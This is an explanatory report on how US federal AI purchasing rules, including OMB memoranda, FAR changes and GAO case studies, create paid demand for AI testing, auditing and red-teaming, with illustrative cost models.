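# Government Procurement Requirements as a Source of Demand for AI Assurance and Safety Tools

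## How governments buy AI and what AI assurance is

Government procurement is the process by which public bodies buy goods and services from companies, and these purchases increasingly include artificial intelligence (AI). US federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The purchases in the review include chatbots for office staff, facial matching at airports, and a system that analyzes imagery for potential military targets.

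A government that buys an AI system can set conditions on the sale, such as test results, documentation of how the vendor built the model, or the right to keep checking the system after delivery. These purchasing rules matter for AI safety because somebody then has to do that work and somebody has to pay for it.

### AI assurance and safety tooling

AI assurance is work that produces evidence about whether an AI system is safe, secure and reliable, including testing, auditing, certification and monitoring. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) adds that it can help show compliance with standards and regulations. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and specialists in cyber security and quality management later adopted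 it. Defense officials use the older phrase "test and evaluation" for measuring a system against stated criteria before and during use.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for example, bought and used a model that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA officials told GAO that the model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected accuracy problems with images from regions unlike those in its training data. Assurance would include comparing the model's assessments with those of human inspectors in each region.

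Safety tooling is software used for this work. One example would be a program that reruns the comparison each time the vendor updates the damage model and alerts FEMA when accuracy drops. Another would be software that automates red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its failures. The comparison and the software can reveal problems, but the developer has to fix them, and a budget for assurance does not necessarily pay for the repairs.

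### The steps of a federal purchase

A US federal purchase starts with a need and ends, sometimes many years later, with a decision to renew or stop. GAO examined 13 AI purchases that are not a representative sample but show what can go wrong.

Ideally, an agency works out what it needs before looking for a product, but with AI the order is sometimes reversed. When the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's shared purchasing, bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor offered an add-on chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Agencies can get new capabilities quickly this way, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warns that buying without AI-specific terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

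The agency then does market research to find out which vendors sell what it needs and whether an existing contract already covers the purchase. At this step, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) considered ready-made options and decided on a custom contract. It then hired a single vendor to build a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses.

The agency then publishes a solicitation, a document that describes what it wants and invites companies to make offers. A testing requirement begins to affect companies commercially at this stage, because every bidder has to plan for it and include its cost in the bid. In its policy, the White House budget office tells agencies to warn vendors at this stage about extra documentation for high-impact AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety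 or access to services.

Agency staff evaluate vendors' offers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* explains. They need to know what good evidence looks like, and often they don't. VA officials buying a system to help assess benefits claims told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical experts. The managers of Maven, the military program for analyzing imagery, avoided part of this problem by giving several vendors small contracts and trying out their products before committing to larger contracts.

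Award is the formal choice of the winning bidder. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a contract specialist drafts the decision and a contracting officer approves it, according to the CDC's *Contracting Process*. The agency notifies the losing bidders and debriefs those who ask. VA leaders told GAO that awarding a contract under the standard regulation can take two years, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation.

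The contract terms determine what a vendor owes. Maven's early contracts contained few AI requirements because the Pentagon wanted the capability as fast as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to account for deliverables that the contracts did not clearly describe, so they wrote performance measures into later ones. A "flow-down" clause, which the main contractor must impose on its subcontractors, can also bind firms that the government never deals with directly. State governments' AI contracts can contain little that is specific to AI. In thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency, 3.0% addressed cybersecurity, and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026).

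After awarding a contract, the agency monitors the vendor's work within the limits of the contract's terms. FEMA ran into those limits with a second AI purchase, a generative tool that helped draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Its staff could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one, which left little room for AI-specific terms. They told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to do the post-award testing they wanted.

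Finally, the agency renews the contract, lets it lapse or terminates it. VA dropped its suicide-prevention tool in January 2023, before it reached production, because it did not improve on existing systems enough to justify the cost. FEMA kept the vendor of its damage model for another 12 months, though its staff had not documented the weaknesses they had found. By February 2026, FEMA had retired that system. With good assurance evidence, an agency can make this decision on the merits instead of relying on what its current staff remember.

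### Who sets policy and who signs

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets purchasing policy for the executive branch, largely through memoranda to agencies. These memoranda do not bind companies, so a vendor has to give the government a test report only if a law or its contract requires one.

GSA runs contracts that many agencies share. In 2025 it launched OneGov, a program to buy technology for the whole government, and that August it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OMB has told agencies to consolidate more of their common purchases through GSA. If they do, including or omitting a testing requirement in one GSA agreement could affect dozens of agencies.

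Individual agencies decide what they need, spend their own budgets and write internal policies to carry out OMB's instructions. Contracting officers hold the power to commit the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026) lets them enter into, administer or terminate contracts within limits that their superiors set in writing, and requires them to make sure before signing that the contract meets all requirements of law, executive orders and regulations. An engineer or an OMB official may recommend a red-teaming exercise, but a vendor becomes obliged to do it when a contracting officer puts it in the contract.

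The Defense Department follows the same basic regulation with its own supplement, and it has separate rules for testing and security. It is also harder to observe because, unlike most agencies, it does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. GAO had to choose its defense cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

### The purchasing regulation and the types of agreement

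Most federal contracts fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which took effect in 1984. The FAR governs how agencies advertise, compete, price and manage contracts, and supplies many of the standard clauses. It also gives agencies faster procedures for buying commercial products (those that companies sell to the general public), which include much AI software.

The government is now rewriting the whole regulation. In 2025 the FAR Council, the body that maintains it, issued replacement text, and nearly all agencies adopted it through class deviations, which are authorized departures from the regulation across a class of contracts. OMB (2026) announced the first batch of formal proposed rules in June 2026. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the council had issued eight of the 12 planned proposed rules by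 September. Contractors may therefore hold some contracts under the original text and others under the deviation text, with a third version to come, according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*.

The important proposal for assurance is that each standard clause would state whether it applies to commercial purchases, and an agency would need a deviation to add others. Ross Nodurft, who heads a technology trade group, welcomes this in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) as an end to long checklists of clauses. The change would probably also make it harder for a single agency to add its own AI testing clause. However, the drafts give agencies some new flexibility to tailor commercial clauses, and Nodurft wants guardrails on that flexibility.

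Under the FAR, an agency can sign a new contract with one company. The contract can set a fixed price if the agency can define the work well, or reimburse the company's costs if it can't. Using an existing agreement is often quicker. Under GSA's schedule contracts, GSA approves vendors and negotiates prices in advance, and agencies then place orders. An agency can also set up a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes prices and terms with approved vendors for repeated purchases. These agreements don't guarantee any orders, so a company that wins one may never receive any money from it.

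Other transaction agreements fall largely outside the FAR. Congress has authorized certain agencies, including the Defense Department, to use them for research and prototypes and, under some conditions, for later production. They appeal to technology companies that don't want to adopt government accounting systems or accept the usual intellectual property clauses. They also lack many of the FAR's default protections, so officials must decide which ones to include. An agreement will include a testing requirement if someone negotiates one. GAO has found that these agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts.

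### Ceiling and obligation

News reports about government AI deals usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The obligation, which is the money it has legally committed, can be much smaller.

In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI an other transaction agreement to develop prototypes for military and administrative use. The Pentagon's award notice valued the agreement at $200,000,000, of which $1,999,998, or about 1%, was obligated at the time of award. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that the work was due to finish in July 2026, whereas other large Pentagon technology contracts may run for a decade and guarantee only a small part of the advertised sum, leaving the rest to options that the department may never exercise.

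The agreement now looks more like those contracts. HigherGov, a commercial service that republishes federal contract records, still listed about $2.0 million in total obligations when the record last changed on March 31, 2026, nine months into the "$200 million" deal. The end date had moved to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Later modifications may have added money.

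GAO counts four leading AI companies with agreements of this size, so the ceilings total $800 million. That total is a poor measure of what the department has committed. Even the amounts obligated overstate spending on assurance, because the agreements pay mainly for building AI capabilities. Any testing is part of that work, and its cost need not be listed separately.

### Three ways to pay for assurance

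A government can require the vendor to test its own system, or hire someone to test it, and hand over the results as evidence. The agency pays indirectly if the vendor can raise its price to cover the work, and the cost rarely shows up in public records. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, so a contract that asks only for "testing" lets the vendor decide what counts as testing.

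A government can instead require a check by a third-party assessor, an organization independent of both buyer and seller. The vendor usually pays the assessor. This requirement creates demand for outside firms, whereas a vendor that only has to supply evidence may have its own engineers produce it.

The government can also buy the tests or tools itself. The Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared AI infrastructure, has a contract for test and evaluation services. GSA runs performance tests on leading models for USAi, its chat platform for federal staff, in part to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. When an agency hires an outside tester, the payment can appear in federal contract records, but testing by the agency's own employees provides assurance without creating business for any company.

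Governments can already ask for AI assurance at almost every step of a purchase. It is not yet clear whether their requirements create paying customers for AI safety work, how much spending they have caused, or which kinds of safety work get the money.

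## How a contract requirement turns into paid safety work

A testing requirement brings in money for AI safety work only if agencies apply it to their purchases and check that vendors comply. Even then, assurance is usually a small part of what a contract costs. Multiplying these shares together gives a rough estimate of paid demand:

Paid demand = covered AI spending × share where the requirement applies and agencies do not waive it × share of that where agencies enforce it × assurance cost as a share of contract value

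Suppose agencies spend $10 billion a year on AI under a purchasing rule. The rule's testing requirement applies, with no waiver, to 30% of that money, or $3 billion. Agencies enforce it on half of that, or $1.5 billion. If assurance costs 3% of the value of those contracts, paid demand is $45 million a year.

Vendors' own engineers will do some of this work. If vendors and agencies buy 40% of it from outside firms, the outside market is $18 million, or less than 0.2% of the original $10 billion. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a large AI budget can support only a small assurance industry.

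The government can enforce a contract requirement without reading every test report. The False Claims Act penalizes false claims for government money, so a contractor that certifies compliance can be liable if an AI supplier's failure makes the certification false. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that this gives contractors a strong incentive to impose AI terms on their suppliers. Some vendors will therefore pay for testing even if they never expect an inspection.

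The formula also leaves out some spending. An agency can make testing a pass-or-fail condition, or it can give a better rating to bidders that have done it. The better rating does not require testing, but vendors may still pay for tests to win the contract. Tillipman thinks the rating advantage is often more powerful than a condition at first, and that it can later become one.

### Which factor matters most

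Doubling any factor doubles demand, so the factors differ only in how much each could plausibly change. The table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example. The ranges are also illustrative.

| Factor (value in the example) | Range | Paid demand | Outside market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered AI spending ($10 billion) | $5–20 billion | $22.5–90 million | $9–36 million |
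| Requirement applies, no waiver (30%) | 10–60% | $15–90 million | $6–36 million |
| Enforced (50%) | 10–90% | $9–81 million | $3.6–32.4 million |
| Assurance cost (3% of contract value) | 0.5–10% | $7.5–150 million | $3–60 million |
| Share from outside firms (40%) | 10–80% | $45 million | $4.5–36 million |

Over these ranges, assurance cost has the largest effect, changing the result by a factor of 20. It is hard to estimate because testing costs depend mainly on the system and the depth of the test, and much less on contract size. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, gives rough price estimates that it describes as very uncertain. A limited audit lasting several weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. A $500,000 audit is 0.5% of a $100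 million contract but 50% of a $1 million contract.

European estimates suggest that 3% could be too low for high-risk systems. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that the European Commission expected its 2021 draft of the AI Act to add 6–10% to the cost of developing such systems, and that a study it commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. However, these figures include the cost of meeting the requirements as well as proving compliance, and only the proof counts as assurance. The Commission also called its figure a theoretical maximum, because it assumed that companies were not yet doing any of the required work.

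Enforcement has a smaller range in the table, but a government can let it fall almost to zero without changing the rule. The Pentagon at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic (Schoemaker 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*). The Pentagon later planned audits for its suppliers, but after they objected, it cut the number of vendors that would need one from 221,286 to 78,085, which removed about 65% of the potential customers for outside assessors.

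The factors also affect each other. A stricter test costs more, which gives vendors a reason to ask for waivers. If the assurance cost in the example doubles to 6% but waivers cut the share covered by the requirement from 30% to 15%, demand stays at $45 million.

### When a vendor complies

A vendor can refuse the terms and give up its government sales. It will comply if its margin on those sales covers the cost of compliance. Part of that cost is fixed, such as building a test suite, and part is variable, such as monitoring that grows with use. The condition is:

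Margin × government sales ≥ variable cost rate × government sales + fixed cost

The margin here is what the vendor earns on government sales before compliance costs, as a share of those sales. Suppose the margin is 40%, variable compliance costs are 2% of sales, and the fixed compliance cost is $10 million. A vendor with $50 million of government sales earns $20 million on them and would have $9 million left after paying $11 million to comply, so it complies. A vendor with $5 million of government sales earns $2 million and would have to pay $10.1 million, so it leaves the market or asks for a waiver. The break-even point is about $26 million of sales, which is the fixed cost divided by the difference between the margin and the variable cost rate.

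The 40% margin is plausible but far from certain. Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists who put the average AI company's profit margin at 50–60%, but they add that many AI companies lose money for years. The larger vendor's $11 million is 22% of its government sales, far above the 3% in the demand example. Compliance can involve rebuilding a product to pass the tests, which may cost much more than the tests themselves.

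A fixed cost is easier to bear when it is spread over several years. If the $10 million pays for tools that last five years, the cost comes to $2 million a year, and the break-even point falls to about $5.3 million of annual sales. The smaller vendor would then fall just short of it. But a vendor will spread the cost this way only if it expects the requirement and the sales to last.

That expectation can be wrong. An earlier OMB memo told agencies buying generative AI for general use across an organization to require vendors to provide documentation of red-teaming results. HackerOne, which sells red-teaming and stood to benefit, had recommended the requirement and welcomed it in *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*. OMB has since rescinded the memo, so a company that had hired testers expecting years of federal demand would have had to find other customers.

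### Small firms and competition

Fixed costs are hardest on small vendors and small contracts. The median value in a set of more than 600 state AI contracts is about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, even a limited audit would take 30–60% of a contract that size. If the vendor's margin were 40%, the audit would take most or all of the profit, unless the vendor could use the same audit to win other customers.

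Small and medium-sized firms make up 99% of UK businesses but receive 20% of direct public procurement spending, according to Connected Places Catapult's *IPEC Research*. Even supporters of purchasing rules accept that compliance can widen this gap. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) recommend procurement as one of four market mechanisms for reducing AI risk, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. But they concede that the resources needed for compliance create barriers to entry and may reduce competition.

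Vendors that stay may then be able to charge more. Siegmann and Anderljung expected something similar from the EU's AI Act. They thought large companies with established compliance departments might keep investing while smaller ones pulled back, and that higher barriers to entry could make successful firms' profits more secure. They found the evidence from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, weak and inconclusive. Interviews with German start-ups did not settle whether the law had helped or hurt innovation, while other researchers reported that it favored large companies.

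Demand for assurance does not necessarily fall when small vendors leave the market. If an agency buys the same product from a larger company that complies, the testing still happens, though the agency has fewer suppliers to choose from. A waiver keeps the small vendor in the market but removes the paid assurance work. An agency that badly wants a niche product will probably grant a waiver.

Governments can ease this trade-off by lowering the fixed cost. Schoemaker recommends that they reserve expensive audits for higher-risk systems. They could also accept one report for many contracts or pay for the tests themselves. If the fixed cost in the example fell from $10 million to $500,000, the break-even point would drop to about $1.3 million of sales, and the vendor with $5 million of sales would comply. Assurance firms might then earn less from each vendor but serve more vendors.

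### One product or two

Spillover occurs when work done for government customers also benefits everyone else who uses the product. A test suite costs about as much to build for one customer as for a thousand. If a federal red-teaming exercise exposes a flaw in a widely used model and the developer fixes the model itself, commercial customers get the fix too. A government can therefore change the whole product even if it provides only 5% of the vendor's revenue.

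The vendor can avoid this by selling a separate government version. Siegmann and Anderljung analyze the same choice for companies facing EU regulation. A company that has already paid the fixed cost of compliance compares the variable cost of extending compliance to all its customers with the cost of maintaining two products. It also considers whether other customers would prefer the compliant version.

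Suppose the vendor with $50 million in government sales has another $950 million in commercial sales. If variable compliance costs are 2% of sales, extending compliance to commercial customers costs $19 million a year, and the vendor will probably split the product if maintaining a separate version costs less than that. If variable costs are only 0.2%, the extension costs $1.9 million, and a single version is more likely to be cheaper.

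The cost of a separate version depends on how early in development the required change comes. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changes near the start, such as different training data, which may force a company to train and maintain two systems. Versions that differ only in later changes are much cheaper to maintain. In response to a 2018 revision of European rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An agency that asks for an extra output filter should therefore expect less spillover than one whose requirements affect how the vendor trains the model. Even when the vendor changes only the agency's version, tests of the underlying model can provide evidence about every version built on it.

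Schoemaker says that companies often carry federal requirements into their commercial business. Tillipman says vendors did this with Section 508, the US law requiring agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, because it was cheaper to build accessibility into the product than to keep separate federal and commercial lines. Terms that contractors pass on to suppliers can extend this effect to the developers of the underlying models.

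Spillover is good for safety but doesn't necessarily create a large market. When one set of tests serves every customer, the public gets more protection from each dollar, but assurance firms have less to sell. Their market grows if vendors also start paying to test their purely commercial products, spending that the demand formula leaves out.

### Additional demand

Vendors would probably have spent some of the example's $45 million on assurance without the requirement, so only the rest counts as additional demand. If they would have spent $30 million on the same tests anyway, the requirement adds $15 million. Likewise, if vendors were already buying $12 million of the $18 million in outside services, outside firms gain $6 million of new business.

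This correction could be large for the leading AI developers, which already test their models and sometimes let outsiders examine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, and how OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Laws such as California's SB 53 cover some of the same risks. An agency that asks one of these companies for red-teaming results may get a copy of an existing report.

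A requirement creates more new work if it asks for something vendors don't already do. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no better access to models than ordinary users did, and that companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators access for a new assessment. A contract that required deeper access, or new tests after each major update, would probably create more new work than one that asked for existing documents. It would also cost the vendor more and increase the pressure for waivers.

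Another possible deduction is the work that the requirement displaces. A company might staff its contract documentation by moving engineers from safety research. Spending on assurance would then rise, but total spending on safety might not.

*Public Procurement as an Innovation Policy*, a survey by Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo (2023), describes a model by De Chiara and Iossa in which grants lead firms to replace their own money with public money on projects they already preferred. Procurement instead steers firms toward the projects that the government prefers, so its value depends on how well the government chooses. For AI, a badly chosen test could draw money away from more useful safety work.

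A before-and-after comparison would overstate how much demand a requirement adds if spending on AI testing was rising anyway. Comparing vendors that sell to the government with similar vendors that don't would be better, but the requirement may also change what the second group does.

### Purchasing as innovation policy

Advocates of AI purchasing rules expect them to improve the technology itself as well as create demand for existing tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for the military AI security requirements in the 2026 defense authorization act, says they "create market incentives" for vendors to build security in from the start. This is a prediction about how vendors will respond. Tomei and colleagues credit NASA's strict requirements during the Apollo program with advances in electronics, software and materials that later reached civilian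 products. But NASA also paid companies to develop the technology, so Apollo can't show what the requirements would have achieved without the money.

These claims belong to an older debate about innovation policy. Governments usually support innovation from the supply side, with research grants and tax credits that make development cheaper. Demand-side policy creates customers for the result. *Public procurement and innovation* (Edler and Georghiou, 2007) helped revive interest in public purchasing as a demand-side policy. A large public order can make development worthwhile, and the government takes on some of the risk of being an early user. *Is public procurement the missing lever for UK industrial strategy* (Economics Observatory) explains that a first public contract can also be worth more to a firm than another research grant, because it signals credibility to investors and other customers.

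Critics doubt that this works for ordinary purchasing. Uyarra and Flanagan (2009), in *Understanding the Innovation Impacts of Public Procurement*, argue that the debate relies on a few examples that don't represent most of what governments buy. Public purchasing already has to serve many social goals, and they conclude that it should first serve the immediate purpose of the purchase. They prefer innovation-friendly practices across all purchasing to making it a tool of innovation policy. On this view, an agency buying software to process benefits claims should ask for tests to find out whether the software works, and any stimulus to the testing industry is a bonus.

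Later evidence on whether procurement encourages innovation is mixed. After Germany let agencies include innovation in their selection criteria in 2009, Czarnitzki and colleagues found that winning such contracts had a robust but small effect on firms' innovation, while standard contracts had no detectable effect. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms with government contracts for facial recognition went on to innovate more for commercial customers as well. Chiappinelli and colleagues review both studies and conclude that there is still too little research to establish when procurement is effective. The innovations it produces tend to be incremental, and the effects seem strongest for new, small and financially constrained firms. These are also the firms that high fixed compliance costs are most likely to drive out.

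Researchers often can't establish cause and effect because they lack data linking contracts to individual firms, according to *Impacts of policy-driven public procurement*, a review of methods in the field.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to testing requirements, because in most of this research the government buys the new product itself. A requirement that an AI vendor test its chatbot is closer to regulation, because the government is buying the chatbot and testing is a condition of the sale. In Aschhoff and Sofka's survey of German firms, public procurement improved the market success of firms' innovations, while regulation had no significant effect. The favorable findings therefore seem to apply best where an agency buys tests or testing software directly.

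Incremental innovation would still help AI safety, since many vendors could adopt existing tests. But it won't supply methods that nobody has invented yet, such as universal AI tests. Grants may be better suited to that research, with purchasing rules spreading the results. Some evidence from Eastern Europe supports combining the two. Stojčić and colleagues found the largest additional effect on innovation among firms that received both innovation contracts and other financial support.

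Results also depend heavily on the officials who do the buying. Decarolis and colleagues measured these officials' effect by studying deaths of managers at US agencies, and found that research contracts produced fewer and less influential patents after a manager died. Giuffrida and Raiteri found that patenting rose sharply when contracting officers' workloads fell, and that heavy workloads hurt small and inexperienced suppliers most, because they need the most guidance.

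## What US civilian purchasing policy asks for, and what reaches the contract

The White House budget office, OMB, has issued five memoranda since 2024 that shape what federal agencies ask of AI vendors. It has withdrawn the two from the Biden administration; the other three are in force. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures. A testing requirement in a memorandum must still pass through an agency's own policy before it reaches a contract.

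### The 2024 purchasing memo and its replacement

On paper, the Biden administration's purchasing memo did more than the later ones to create work for safety testers. Under OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024), an agency buying generative AI for general use had to include a contract requirement that the vendor document its testing before and after deployment, its red-teaming results (including any from outside firms) and what it did about the problems. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the technical basis for the conclusions. OMB also encouraged agencies to ask for tests in nine areas of risk, such as false content, security violations, and information about chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

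The memo had further rules for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to make existing contracts for such systems comply with it and with M-24-10, a March 2024 memo that set minimum risk practices for agencies using such AI. As far as practicable, they also had to require vendors to have a process for reporting serious malfunctions within 72 hours or on a schedule that suited the severity. Vendors had to let others, who could include assurance firms, run tests on the agency's behalf. OMB also told agencies to include the cost of risk management in their budget requests.

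For AI that did not affect rights or safety, the memo covered solicitations starting March 23, 2025, 180 days after its publication. OMB replaced it 11 days later, on April 3. Many vendors of general-purpose chatbots therefore probably never had to provide a red-teaming report under the memo.

The Trump administration's replacement is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22 (the "purchasing memo" below). It dropped the red-teaming documents, the incident reports and the deadline for updating existing contracts. It kept the agency's right to continue testing a system during the contract, and the advice to use test data the vendor cannot see. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government’s new AI use procurement standards* describes the 2025 guidance as sharing "the same DNA" as the Biden-era rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy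 and Technology, an advocacy group, told IAPP that the guidance refined what was already in place.

M-24-18 said that contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI must not stop agencies from disclosing test results, but the 2025 version protects only internal disclosure. This small edit could affect the testing market. If a vendor negotiates a ban on sharing results more widely, other buyers cannot rely on the agency's test and may have to pay for their own.

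### Who has to do the testing

On the same day in April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21 (the "use memo"), which covers how agencies use AI, whether they buy it or build it. The memo sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as housing, credit, health or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and take feedback from users and the public. They must stop any use that doesn't comply.

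The table sorts the main testing and documentation terms in the three current memos. The last two rows come from OMB's December 2025 memo on large language models.

| Provision | Memo | Required or encouraged | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test high-impact AI before deployment | Use | Required | Agency, with help from the vendor if the agency lacks access |
| Write an impact assessment and have someone outside the project review it | Use | Required | Agency |
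| Monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects | Use | Required, with testing "where feasible" | Agency |
| Test proposed products before choosing a vendor | Purchasing | Required "to the greatest extent practicable" | Agency |
| Keep a contractual right to evaluate the system regularly | Purchasing | Required | Vendor gives access and time; either side may run the tests |
| Use test data that the agency has defined | Purchasing | Required for independent evaluations; hiding the data from the vendor is a "should" | Agency |
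| Describe the vendor's testing procedures in the contract | Purchasing | Required | Vendor and agency |
| Monitor performance and correct unacceptable behavior | Purchasing | Encouraged | Vendor |
| Meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old one | Purchasing | Encouraged | Vendor |
| Supply basic documents and a feedback channel | Language models | Required | Vendor, often with the developer's material |
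| Supply bias tests and details of red-teaming for bias | Language models | Optional | Vendor |

The agency does most of the required testing, and most of the work a vendor might pay an assurance firm to do is optional. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) buys a new system that helps doctors read breast scans. VA has to test it before relying on it. For independent evaluations, VA has to choose the scans itself, and they should be ones the vendor hasn't seen, because a vendor that knows the test can tune its product to pass. The vendor has to give VA enough access and time for the testing. VA also has to write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by a VA employee who did not help develop the system. VA may hire an outside tester or make the vendor hire one, but it doesn't have to do either.

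VA could also let the vendor run the tests, as long as VA watches closely and the results are detailed enough for someone else to check, if practicable. Under OMB's use memo, agencies that can't see inside a model can question it and observe the answers, or give their evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. Giving the vendor this data is hard to reconcile with the purchasing memo's advice to keep test data away from the vendor, but it may prove popular because it is cheaper for the agency.

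The qualifier "to the greatest extent practicable" also matters, because it lets an agency with no testers and a tight deadline skip the test before award. OMB's purchasing memo says agencies "must" do this testing, but GAO's summary of the memo lists it among the things that agencies "are encouraged" to do. A contracting officer in a hurry can also read the requirement as a suggestion.

Neither 2025 memo covers national security systems. The purchasing memo also excludes common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses when the contract doesn't call for it, either. The use memo exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves the pilots, though the agency must still apply the practices where it can.

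### Documents for language models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires large language models bought by agencies to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. OMB memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turns these principles into contract terms.

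Agencies have to request four things from vendors:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and evaluation scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

The leading developers already publish usage policies and system cards, so this list probably adds little new testing.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the vendor's bias evaluations and methods, or benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy. It can also ask how the vendor uses red-teaming to protect against biased answers. That is much narrower than the 2024 list, which extended to biological threats and security violations. OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), where possible.

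The memo is stronger on scope and enforcement. It applies to every language model an agency buys, whatever the use, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages compliance. It covers orders as well as new solicitations, and agencies are to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Agencies should also state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The wording may also expose vendors to claims under the False Claims Act, which depend partly on whether a broken requirement was material to payment.

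OMB has therefore attached a serious penalty to fairly light documentation requirements. A vendor might buy outside bias tests to protect itself, even though the memo doesn't require them, or it might decide that hiring a careful lawyer would cost less.

Agencies often buy a model from a reseller rather than its developer, and OMB acknowledges that the available information then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. A flow-down clause can help only if the developer agrees to sign it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and GSA issued its own government-wide purchasing clause that fall, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*.

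### What GAO found in older contracts

For its April 2026 report, GAO examined four AI purchases each at the Defense and Homeland Security departments, three at VA and two at GSA. It chose them to vary in type of AI, type of contract, stage of purchase and effect on the public, so its findings cannot be used to estimate percentages for all federal AI contracts. GAO staff read 44 contracts and other agreements and interviewed the officials responsible, as well as senior purchasing officials at these agencies and the Commerce Department.

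GAO's sample also predates the purchasing memo, so it shows earlier problems but not whether the new terms are now reaching contracts. Agencies awarded all 44 contracts and agreements between September 2018 and February 2025. OMB released the memo that April, and it covers solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, along with later renewals of older contracts.

Several of the problems began with the choice of contract. FEMA, for example, used an existing contract, which ruled out post-award testing of its planning tool. This could happen again because the purchasing memo's start date refers only to newly solicited contracts and renewals, whereas the language-model memo explicitly covers new orders. An agency could argue that an order under an older contract does not need the new testing terms until that contract comes up for renewal.

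Terms that are missing at award are hard to add afterward. Officials had not secured the necessary data rights for FEMA's building-damage model, for example, so they couldn't share its output with state and federal partners. The managers of Maven, the military imagery program, could correct the vague terms of early contracts in later ones because they kept buying, but an agency that buys only once may not get that chance.

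Even officials who wanted AI contract terms did not always have good ones. VA staff working on benefits claims told GAO that their department's standard AI contract language was out of date and that its security terms didn't protect veterans' information well enough. They were writing better terms themselves and said standard language for the whole government would help. Standard terms for testing are harder to write while there are no universal AI tests.

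All five agencies said they lacked access to technical experts. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, officials buying a system that detects unusual network activity had trouble getting data scientists and security specialists, which delayed their purchasing work. Such a shortage could increase demand for outside testers, but someone at the agency still has to know what to ask for, find the budget and judge the result.

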